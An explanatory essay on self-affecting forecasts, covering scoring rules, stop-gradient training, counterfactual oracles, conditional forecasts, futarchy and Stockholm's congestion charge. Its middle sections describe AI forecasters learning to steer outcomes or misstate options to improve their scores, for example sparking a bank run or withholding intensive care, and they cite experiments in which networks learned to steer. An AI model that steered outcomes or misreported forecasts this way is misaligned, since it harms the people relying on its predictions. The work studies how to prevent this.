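Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against building voters' reactions into an election forecast, even where the data would allow it. They accept that doing so might make the forecast more accurate, but they prefer one that outsiders can audit and that is not meant to manipulate voters. The same concern applies to a council's forecast, although leaving the reaction out can make it less accurate. An analyst could publish her private figure and her estimate of the reaction separately so that a critic can check each, but readers would then react to both numbers.

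## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will say

The analysts in the examples so far wanted to publish a correct figure but lacked a good estimate of R. Suppose instead that an analyst knows R exactly and is paid according to her Brier score. She will then usually earn the most by publishing a wrong figure.

### Why honesty stops paying

When the charge's chance of survival stayed at 0.6 whatever the analyst reported, her average Brier score was 0.24 plus the square of her misreport. The 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. It reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and she could do nothing about it. If her forecast affects the outcome, both parts of the score depend on the figure p that she publishes:

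average Brier score = [p − R(p)]² + R(p)[1 − R(p)].

An honest forecast minimises the squared gap, but the uncertainty is smallest when R(p) is close to 0 or 1. The forecaster can therefore improve her score by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more certain, even if that forecast is slightly wrong.

In a fourth city, confident forecasts discourage the charge's opponents, and R(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 0.70.

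| Published forecast | True chance | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.2240 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.85 | 0.730 | 0.0144 | 0.1971 | 0.2115 |

The best-scoring report is 0.767. It raises the charge's chance to 0.713, which lowers her score by 0.0055, but it still overstates that chance by about five percentage points, which adds 0.0028.

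If residents react more strongly, she scores best by exaggerating as much as she can. Let R(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, so that the honest forecast is still 0.70. Her average score is then 0.35 − 0.2p, which falls, and so improves, as p rises. She should therefore announce that the charge is certain to survive. Its true chance is then 0.85, so her forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points, but her average score is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast.

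For any smooth R, a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 differs from the true probability by the slope of R times the report's distance from one half. In the fourth city that is 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053. The same formula covers forecasts that people counteract. If R(p) = 0.84 − 0.2p, the honest forecast is still 0.70, but the best-scoring report is 0.671, because a lower figure alarms the charge's supporters and raises its chance to 0.706. In the second city, where R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the honest forecast is exactly 0.5, and the analyst has no reason to report anything else.

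The results are more troubling when several forecasts are correct. For the bank described earlier, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. A forecaster paid by the Brier score would instead publish 1, which makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives her an average score of 0.054. The best forecast that keeps depositors calm is about 0.03, which gives her 0.078. Lower scores are better, so an AI that a newspaper rewarded this way would have an incentive to start a bank run.

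### How wrong the best-scoring report can be

Other scoring rules have the same fault. Oesterheld and colleagues studied strictly proper rules, under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, they constructed a response R whose only fixed point is that forecast, but under which a different report scores better. R has a slope below 1 in their construction, so the problem arises even where the world dampens the forecast's effect. Boeken and colleagues also found that the classical rules need not be proper when forecasts influence what they predict.

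These cases are not rare. If one draws R at random from a suitably smooth family of curves, the probability that a fixed point between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring report is zero. To see why, let G(p) be the average payment to an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. A best-scoring report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

If the report is honest, the left side is zero. Then either the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, and both would be coincidences.

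Oesterheld and colleagues use the same relation to limit how far the best-scoring report can be from the truth. The gap is at most L_f L_G / γ, where:

- L_f is the steepest slope of R, which measures the forecaster's influence.
- L_G is the steepest slope of G, which measures how much she can gain by making the outcome more predictable.
- γ is the least curvature of G, which measures how heavily the rule penalises a misreport.

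If the payment is one minus the Brier score, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the analyst's error is at most half the steepest slope of R. In the fourth city that limit is 0.10, and her error was 0.053. If the honest forecast there had been 0.875, her best choice would have been to report 1. The true chance would then have been 0.90, and her error would have reached the limit.

Her report can be much further from the honest forecast than from the true chance, because the true chance moves with the report. When L_f is below 1, the report's distance from the honest forecast is at most L_f L_G / γ divided by 1 − L_f. With a slope of 0.5 and an honest forecast of 0.51, the best-scoring report is 1, and the true chance becomes 0.755. The analyst is wrong by about 25 points, and her report has made a nearly even contest a likely win for the charge.

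When there are only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule for which G′ is small compared with G″. For example, if G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. With a slope of 0.2 and K = 20, the best-scoring report is never off by more than 0.01. But under this rule a small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is 0.75 as when it is 0.25, so a forecaster would have little reason to take care over unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that guarantees a small error has stakes that vary exponentially, and they warn that an AI trained under one may predict badly where the stakes are low. The exponential rule also gives higher scores at higher fixed points, so the newspaper's AI would publish a figure close to 0.9.

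An analyst who must say whether the council will keep, amend or repeal the charge faces three outcomes, and with three or more outcomes no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The best guarantee shrinks only in proportion to L_f. The limit above can't be pushed towards zero for a geometric reason. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G has contour lines there, along which its value is constant. Where a contour bends like a circle of radius r, the steepness of G divided by its least curvature is at least r. To keep this ratio tiny everywhere, every contour would have to bend as tightly as a tiny circle and would therefore be short. But one contour has to divide the triangle into two equal areas, which a short contour can't do.

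Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large the errors would be under the Brier score when R is linear. With two outcomes, the largest error rose to 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5. It fell at steeper slopes, because R then lies closer to the diagonal, where any forecast comes true. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses and solved 948 of them within their time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.10, about what results from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The median was 0.076. These figures are not estimates for real forecasters, because the random responses let a forecast change the outcome far more than most policy forecasts probably could.

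### When a trained model would steer

The results above assume that the forecaster chooses her report for the score it will earn, but an AI model trained to predict may not choose its forecasts that way. Developers can train it on past data, which its forecasts cannot change, so training does not reward it for steering the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model might come to steer anyway.

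One is search, in which a model might generate several possible forecasts, estimate the score each would earn once published, and choose the one with the highest estimate. Developers could build in such a search, or the model could learn it. Another is selection outside the usual training updates, as when developers keep the best of many models or customers drop forecasters with poor records.

A model might also generalise from past data in an unintended way. On data it cannot influence, a model that gives its best estimate and a model that gives whichever forecast will score best make identical forecasts. Training on such data does not favour either model, and they differ only once people start to act on the forecasts. Finally, developers may one day build powerful models without using gradients to make the small adjustments that reduce a model's error, and the reassurance about ordinary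 training would not apply to those models.

Competition between forecasters pushes them only weakly towards steering when people barely react to forecasts, but strongly when people react a lot. Suppose customers compare the records of two forecasters working in similar cities, one who is honest and one who always gives the best-scoring report. If R(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, their average scores differ by only 0.0027, and each would have to make about 50,000 forecasts before the difference was twice its standard error. If R(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, about 180 forecasts each would be enough.

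Hudson also trained small neural networks in an invented setting with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The networks predicted what would follow each action, and a simulated decision-maker mostly chose the actions whose predicted outcomes it valued most. Hudson designed the training updates to account for how the predictions changed that choice. The networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. They became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson changed the updates so that they no longer accounted for the predictions' effect on the choice, networks that had already learned to steer did so less.

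This experiment shows that a network can learn to steer when its training rewards steering, but not how likely a model is to start steering by any of the four routes when nobody intends it to.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Hudson's correction is an example of a stop-gradient, which makes a training update treat some quantity as fixed. If the payment is one minus the Brier score, a small increase in p changes the forecaster's average payment at the rate

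2[R(p) − p] + R′(p)(2p − 1).

The part in square brackets pulls the report towards the truth. The rest rewards her for making the outcome more certain, and a stop-gradient removes this reward. In the fourth city, the pull towards the truth is zero at 0.70, but the reward for certainty is 0.08, so full optimisation raises the report to 0.767. With a stop-gradient, the report stays at 0.70.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson show that under this kind of training a forecast can settle only at a fixed point. Ordinary training on new outcomes already works this way if, after each forecast, the update moves the model towards what happened as though the forecast had not affected it. If the updates are small enough, a forecast that starts near a fixed point converges to it whenever the slope of R there is below 1, even if the slope is steeply negative.

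A stop-gradient makes forecasts honest but does not ensure that the fixed point is a good one. In the bank example, as with repeated revision, the starting figure determines whether the model settles at 0.1 or 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than full optimisation, because people get accurate information and the model does not choose the fixed point to serve a goal. That seems right, although depositors lose just as much in a run that starts by accident.

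The protection also depends on details of the training method that are easy to change. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would bring back steering. One method publishes slightly varied forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Another estimates the average score that would follow each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate. In the fourth city, both methods would lead to a forecast of 0.767, even with the same scoring rule and the same residents. Developers could cause a similar effect by trying different training settings and keeping those that gave the best scores after publication.

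Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a broader restriction called consequence-invariant training. The model learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its forecasts. Developers may add those outcomes to the data for a later model, as ordinary observations. The restriction would rule out the search over settings, but it would not stop customers from dropping forecasters with poor records. The paper gives a formal argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and that training does not happen to favour them. Both assumptions need testing in real systems.

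Bengio and colleagues also separate predicting from publishing. Their model estimates what would happen if someone published a given figure, which amounts to estimating R. A separate program then looks for fixed points. If it finds several, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. In the bank example, it could therefore publish 0.1. If no figure is an exact fixed point, it can publish an approximate one.

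Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing between fixed points. Heitzig would instead publish a range, determined in advance by a mathematical rule that leaves nothing to choose. In simple cases, higher forecasts never lower the outcome, and a range provokes only reactions that some single figure in it would also provoke. The range then runs from the chance without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated revision would reach from there. If the chance of a bank run is 30% when nobody publishes a forecast, and repeated revision from 30% would settle at 10%, the range is 10 to 30%.

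This removes the system's discretion, but the answer depends heavily on the chance before publication. If that was 65%, the range would be 65 to 90%. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every fixed point. In this example it gives 10 to 90%, which would be of little use to a depositor. Both versions require an estimate of how people react to ranges as well as to single figures, which is even harder to measure than R.

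### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

An older proposal bases the forecaster's reward only on cases that the forecast cannot affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, no person ever sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens.

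The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody has read its answer. In those cases the answer can't change the outcome, so under a proper scoring rule the oracle again expects the highest reward when it answers honestly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this in a causal diagram where the actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the world.

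The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the charge in the fourth city would survive with probability 0.60 if no forecast appeared. The oracle reports 0.60, residents read the forecast, and the true probability becomes 0.68. The oracle's error of 0.08 is larger than the 0.053 error of the analyst who exaggerated to improve her score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it correctly learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast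 of 10.5 would have come true.

The scheme is also hard to carry out. It works only for questions that an automatic system can score, and the quality of every published answer depends on what the oracle learned from the hidden ones. To train an oracle on congestion charges, some councils would have to adopt a charge and wait two years without ever seeing the forecast they had asked for. They could not ask another oracle, because the first might take into account that they would read the second one's answer, and its forecast would then no longer describe a city without forecasts.

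Other designs avoid hiding real answers. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) erases the answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor how likely an event would be if the predictor's output had no effect on the world, but warns that any probability might appear valid if this premise contradicts the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the imagined world should contain no other AI predictors, or at least none that people listen to. As AI forecasts become more common, that world will resemble the one in which a council has to decide less and less.

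Heitzig objects to all these designs because anyone who reads the answer makes its premise false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". This matters when a decision depends on the exact figure and the forecast will be public. Suppose the council in the fourth city wants to adopt the charge only if the charge has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. The council would reject it on the basis of the oracle's 0.60, although the chance would be 0.68 once residents had read that forecast.

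A counterfactual oracle's answer is more useful when the council wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. The analyst whose warning led a council to add bus routes got a poor Brier score when the charge survived. A counterfactual oracle could give the same warning without hurting its score, because nobody scores the answers that people read.

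A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can also be enough for choosing between options, provided that publishing it does not change their order. If Armstrong and O'Rourke's network published forecasts for all 26 companies, each company would earn 30% more than predicted, but an investor could still pick the most profitable one. The forecast of 0.60 also remains correct if only residents would react to it and the councillors keep it to themselves.

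## Forecasting each option separately

A counterfactual oracle stays honest because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. A more common remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each option, so that the reader's choice between them cannot make the forecaster wrong. This works under a condition that policy forecasts often don't meet. Even when they do, a forecaster paid for accuracy may have a reason to lie about the options she wants the reader to reject.

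### When the option separates the forecast from the outcome

In the pandemic example, no single published probability of many cases could be right, because any figure above one half led the government to prevent them. Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by having the forecaster publish two probabilities of many cases, 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The government reads both and chooses distancing, and few cases follow, as forecast. The other figure is still correct about what would have happened without distancing.

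Their theorem states the general condition in terms of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The option separates the forecast from the outcome if every chain of arrows from the forecast to the outcome passes through the option. The outcome under each option then has the same probability whatever the forecaster publishes, and that probability is the only correct forecast. (The theorem assumes that nothing else influences both the option and the outcome.)

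If some chain bypasses the option, the graph no longer guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The proof constructs a world in which the forecast makes itself wrong through that chain. For instance, a wave comes if and only if the forecaster has not predicted one, whatever the government does.

A correct forecast may still exist without separation. Suppose people keep further apart the worse the forecast is, so that publishing a probability d of many cases under distancing makes the true probability 0.3 − 0.5d. A forecaster who publishes 0.2 will then be right. Conditioning on the government's choice removes the jump that made the original problem insoluble. The public's reaction remains, but it is more likely to be smooth, so the 1954 theorem may apply. The forecaster still has to measure that reaction, however, and, as with Report 9, the forecast for no distancing may change how people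 behave under distancing.

The congestion charge has the same gap. After the council adopts it, p still affects whether opponents fund a repeal campaign and whether firms invest in new delivery routes. The forecaster could add these reactions to the condition, for example by estimating the charge's chance of success if the council adopts it, half the firms reorganise their deliveries and the opponents keep campaigning. Each addition removes one way that p can affect the outcome without changing which option the council chooses. But the council doesn't control the firms or the opponents, so it has to guess what they will do before it can use the forecast, and that guess can now change what it predicts.

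Separation also fails if the options are too broad. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast of each restaurant but not of each dish. A prediction that she won't enjoy the meal may lead her to order something cheap. Similarly, a forecast for "a charge" can influence whether the council sets it at £5 or £15.

Learning is much faster where separation holds. The analyst who retrained on her own results needed five revisions to come within a point of the stable forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round is enough for a conditional forecast, given plentiful data on every option and a model flexible enough to fit them. This is because the data under each option do not depend on earlier published forecasts.

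Johannes Bracher and colleagues, who studied Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, took the simpler approach of asking only for short-term predictions, since new measures would hardly affect the numbers so soon. This is sensible for weekly case counts, but it can't help a council that wants a forecast for the next two years.

### A reason to understate the better option

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found that conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead. In a version of their example, a council chooses between a congestion charge, which has a 0.5 chance of meeting its traffic target, and a parking levy, which has a 0.25 chance. The council takes whichever option has the higher forecast and pays the forecaster by the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better.

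| Forecast for the charge | Forecast for the levy | Council chooses | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | the charge | −0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | the levy | −0.562 |

The forecaster does better by understating her forecast for the charge, because the levy's result is easier to predict than a coin toss. She has the same incentive under the Brier score, where understating it improves her expected score from 0.25 to 0.19. The analysts who exaggerated to improve their scores published figures that turned out wrong. Here, though, the forecast for the levy is exactly right, and nobody can check the false figure for the charge against a result because the council never tries the charge.

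Hudson's hospital example shows how much harm this could do. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right for them, and the one with the best score is exactly 70%, which leaves them without the extra care.

Suppose the unit instead asks for the risk of death with and without extra care, and chooses the option with the lower risk. If the forecaster honestly answers 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the unit gives extra care, and her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds it. Her expected score improves to 0.09, but 90 out of every hundred such patients die instead of 20.

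Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the person paying does not have to say which outcomes she prefers. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for other ways of choosing. If a decision-maker takes the more predictable option only when its forecast is slightly wrong, an ordinary scoring rule rewards the forecaster for making that error, so even the forecast for the option taken is false.

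### Ways to pay for honest forecasts

One solution is to give every option some chance of being tried. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, divide the forecaster's score by the probability with which the decision-maker took the option. Suppose the council takes the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster's expected penalty, using the Brier score, is

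0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875 / 0.1) = 0.4375.

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing which option looks better. If she reports 0.2 for the charge, she adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to her penalty. Chen and colleagues compare the council to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those she is less likely to pick, students have no reason to neglect any.

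They also prove that in a market with many forecasters, the council must give every option some chance of being taken. If the council would never take some option, two forecasters who disagree only about that option can expect the same payment for the same report, so the payment gives neither of them a reason to be truthful about it.

The drawback is that the council must take the option it thinks is worse, in this case one time in ten. It could reduce that to one time in a thousand, but would then have to multiply the score for that option by a thousand. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the organiser's financial risk to a third party, but this doesn't help the residents who have to live with the worse policy. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a very bad option at random.

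In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one option and forecasts only its result. The decision-maker follows the recommendation. If the expert is paid in proportion to how good the result is for the decision-maker, she wants the best option too. But she has no reason to forecast carefully, since she earns the same whether she gives the charge a 0.5 or a 0.9 chance.

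Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose meeting the target is worth 1 to the council and missing it is worth 0, and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier score. Honestly recommending the charge earns the forecaster 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. Recommending the levy earns her 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41, although its result is easier to predict. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the options, here 0.25, to be safe. The council therefore needs a rough idea of that difference before it hears the forecast.

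It also requires putting a value on every possible result in advance, which is easy for a single traffic target but much harder for a policy that also affects noise, shop takings and air quality. Hudson notes that the method can also fail if the result changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it.

Hudson's own solution avoids stating any values. At least two forecasters compete, and each earns her own accuracy score minus her rivals' average. Choosing a more predictable option raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no forecaster gains from it.

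Suppose the council judges each option by the more favourable of two forecasters' reports. If both forecasters are honest, both earn zero. If both put the charge at 0.2, the council chooses the levy and they still earn zero. But either could then switch the council to the charge by reporting 0.5 for it, and beat her rival by 0.09. If one instead puts the levy at 0.9, the council chooses it and she loses by 0.42 to a rival who said 0.25. The core of Hudson's proof is that, when the forecasters know the true chances and a lie leads the council to the wrong option, at least one of them can always gain by correcting it.

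Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works when there are many closely spaced options. A council with 1,024 versions of a charge can ask the forecasters to compare the two halves of the list, then discard the worse half and repeat until one version is left, which takes ten comparisons.

In the toy setting with eight actions, Hudson made some neural networks compete against a frozen copy of themselves that made identical forecasts, and others against a second forecast from the same network with some of its parts randomly switched off. Both kinds became more accurate about all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results with them kept improving after results with non-competing networks had levelled off. In networks that had already learned to steer, steering fell further and faster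 when the two forecasts differed than when Hudson only removed the incentive to steer.

The proof relies on the demanding assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose Ann knows that the charge has a 0.5 chance and the levy 0.25, while Bob agrees about the charge but honestly puts the levy at 0.7. The council averages their forecasts, which Hudson shows is also safe when both forecasters know the truth. If Ann is honest, the averages are 0.5 for the charge and 0.475 for the levy. The council chooses the charge, and she earns nothing because Bob was right about it too. If she lowers her forecast for the charge to 0.4, the council chooses the levy, which Bob understands less well, and she beats him by 0.20. Hudson reports that the networks did not become dishonest when their forecasts differed, but those differences came from random noise, whereas real experts often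 know different things.

Boeken and colleagues propose another method, which directly removes the reward for predictability. They use repeated outcomes to estimate how much of the average Brier score comes from the outcome's uncertainty, then subtract that part, which leaves only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose forty similar cities adopt a charge after a forecast of 0.6, and 26 of the charges survive, a share of 0.65. The squared gap between 0.6 and 0.65 is 0.0025. Chance variation among the forty outcomes inflates it by an estimated 0.65 × 0.35 / 39 = 0.0058, so the forecaster's penalty is 0.0025 − 0.0058 = −0.0033. The penalty can be negative by chance, but on average it equals the true squared gap.

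This works even without separation, provided that a correct forecast exists. But it requires at least two outcomes for each option, so it can't be used for a decision that a government makes only once. It also doesn't penalise the forecaster who understated the charge. Her forecast for the levy is exact, so her expected penalty is zero, as it would be if she were honest. She no longer gains by lying, but has no reason to be truthful about the charge unless some cities try it.

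### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each option. He later proposed a form of government based on them, called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Voters or their representatives choose a measure of success. Traders then bet on that measure in two markets, one for the case where the government adopts a policy and one for the case where it doesn't. The government chooses the option with the higher price, and the organiser cancels all bets in the other market.

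Chen and colleagues show that cancelling those bets gives traders a reason to mislead. A company wants to invest in either solar or wind power, and the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company makes the worse investment, solar. She can then expect to profit from correcting the solar forecast because, like Ann, she gains most from the option that others have misjudged.

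Another objection is that, even when every trader is honest, a market price conditional on a policy's adoption reflects both the policy's effects and the circumstances in which a government would adopt it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made this point with a hypothetical American election.

Suppose a council is considering a congestion charge, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. The council will adopt the charge with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 in a slump. Without the charge, shop sales rise with probability 0.7 in a boom and 0.3 in a slump. The charge lowers both of these probabilities by 0.1. Traders who know all these probabilities will price a rise in sales at 52 cents on the dollar given that the council adopts the charge, and 38 cents given that it doesn't. The charge harms shops in both a boom and a slump, but it looks good for them because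 the council is more likely to adopt it in a boom.

If the council promised to follow the prices, the economy could influence its vote only through the market. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this does not solve the problem. Suppose the council will take whichever option has the higher price when trading closes. The charge has a known 0.6 chance of success. The parking levy will either succeed or fail, with equal probability, and an engineers' report due before the close will reveal which. A trader can safely pay almost $1 today for a contract that pays $1 if the levy succeeds. If the report is bad, the council will choose the charge and she will get her money back. So the levy trades far above the charge today, although its chance of success is lower.

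The market still leads to the right choice here because the report arrives before it closes. The danger is greater if the council treats today's prices as estimates of what each option would do. It is also greater if the council keeps the power to overrule the market, because the prices will then reflect the council's reasons for overruling it.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a coin toss decided whether the city had a charge, the state of the economy could not affect the decision. The prices would then be 40 cents with the charge and 50 cents without it, which correctly shows the harm. Chen and colleagues reached the same remedy by studying incentives, and it has the same drawback. Dynomight calls such solutions "painful". If the council tossed a coin in only one case in a thousand, traders would tie up their money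 in bets that the organiser would almost always cancel. An organiser with a thousand questions could let traders stake the same money on all of them and settle only one, chosen at random, but few councils have a thousand comparable decisions.

Futarchy has gained little traction as a practical way to make decisions, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post that makes the same objection about causation. Most attempts have been in cryptocurrency. Butter's *futarchy today* (2024), a set of slides from a company that builds these markets, gives MetaDAO as an example of judging proposals by their expected effect on a token's price. For early 2025, Butter planned trials with Uniswap, a crypto exchange, and Optimism, a blockchain network, in which projects would compete for funding according to their predicted effect on a chosen metric. Butter preferred this to using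 token prices partly because of confounding, but a metric can be confounded too. If funders support only the projects with the highest prices, the results will show how well those projects did, but not how well they would have done without the money. Controlled trials, which Butter listed among its open research questions, could supply that comparison.

Another weakness of token prices is that the people who submit proposals can influence them. According to *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a proposer can push the price conditional on approval above the price conditional on rejection without creating matching value for the token's owners. For example, someone who can damage the project might tell traders that he will do so if the project rejects his proposal. The post concludes that such systems still need human reviewers to screen proposals, which removes part of their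 appeal.

### Climate scenarios and current-law budgets

Official forecasters have published conditional forecasts for decades. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which projects global temperatures for several paths of emissions. In its 2021 report, the best estimates of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4°C on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest. Publishing these projections has almost no effect on their accuracy, because the warming caused by a given path of emissions doesn't depend on whether people have read them.

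The IPCC does this by conditioning on emissions, which governments do not choose directly. A government chooses taxes and regulations, so someone still has to predict the emissions that would follow from a carbon tax, and firms that read this prediction may invest differently. The 2021 report did not estimate how likely each emissions path was. Such estimates would have helped people plan flood defences, but they would have been partly a forecast of what governments would do, and governments are among the report's main readers.

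Budget offices usually make forecasts assuming that current law will continue. The US Congressional Budget Office projects spending and revenue as if current laws will generally stay the same, and it measures the cost of new bills against this baseline. The baseline can be far from the most likely outcome. In early 2025 the office assumed that most of the 2017 personal income-tax cuts would expire at the end of the year, as the law then required, but Congress extended them in July. As with Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths, the condition for the revenue forecast was never met, so the outcome did not show that the forecast was wrong.

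With a current-law baseline, the office doesn't have to predict the votes of the legislators it advises, but the choice of baseline can still influence those votes. Extending an expiring tax cut adds its whole cost to the deficit when measured against current law, but appears to cost nothing when measured against a baseline in which existing policies continue. Legislators could see the same two revenue forecasts, one with the tax cut and one without, and still disagree about whether the extension was expensive.

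Separation is also weaker for budgets than for the climate, because a law's effect on revenue depends on how taxpayers behave. If a budget office forecasts that an expiring tax cut will cause a recession, firms that read the forecast may postpone investment and bring the recession closer, even though the forecast is conditional on the law.

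## When the forecast changes the values used to judge it

A budget office's forecast may change how much tax firms pay, but it does not change how the office counts the money. A forecast that people will come to like a policy, however, can make them like it more. If a council then adopts the policy because people will approve of it, the council is judging the policy by the same approval that the analyst predicted.

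Suppose a council will adopt a congestion charge only if at least 60% of residents would approve of it two years later. With no published forecast, 55% would. An analyst publishes a forecast, a, of the share who will approve if the charge is adopted. The forecast doesn't change the charge's effect on traffic, but residents who read it look harder for the benefits, so the share who approve is R(a) = 0.39 + 0.4a. If she publishes 65%, then 65% approve. Her forecast is correct, but the council has adopted a charge that would have failed its test if she had published nothing.

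Forecasting each option separately doesn't help here, because the forecast affects the residents' verdict directly rather than through the council's choice. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a similar problem in schools. In a 1968 experiment, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen more than their classmates' had, though a later review cautioned against overstating the effect. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more. She may also mark the pupil's essays more generously, which a second marker who hadn't heard the prediction could expose. But when residents rate a charge more generously because of a forecast, nobody can correct their ratings,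 because those ratings are the outcome the analyst predicted.

### Stockholm before and after the charge

Stockholm is the best-known city where approval of a congestion charge rose after people had lived with it. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. The city ran the charge as a trial from January to July 2006, held a referendum that September and made the charge permanent in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) says the Green party demanded the trial in exchange for supporting the national government, although the mayor had promised voters there would be no charge.

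Just before the trial, 34% of people said they would "probably" or "most likely" vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. The Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) cites a poll of the city's voters that put support at 43%. In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge, up 10 or 19 percentage points depending on the poll. By 2011, support was around 70%, and no party wanted to abolish the charge.

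Eliasson, who had steered the scheme's introduction, compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that the charge working better than people had expected could explain only a minor part of the rise in support. Traffic into and out of the inner city did fall by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. In any one year, people who paid less or thought the charge effective were more likely to support it. But over the years, support rose in every group while beliefs about the charge's effects changed little.

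Eliasson suggests instead that most people had no settled view of congestion charges and judged them by whatever they resembled. Someone who hears "road toll" thinks of taxes, and someone who hears "environmental charge" thinks of nature. About 90% of people in Stockholm wanted the government to spend much more on protecting nature. The share of newspaper articles about the charge that were positive also rose from 3% before the trial to 42% afterwards, while the negative share fell from 39% to 22%. If Eliasson is right, the wording of a preview could change how people judge a charge, even if every figure in the preview were accurate.

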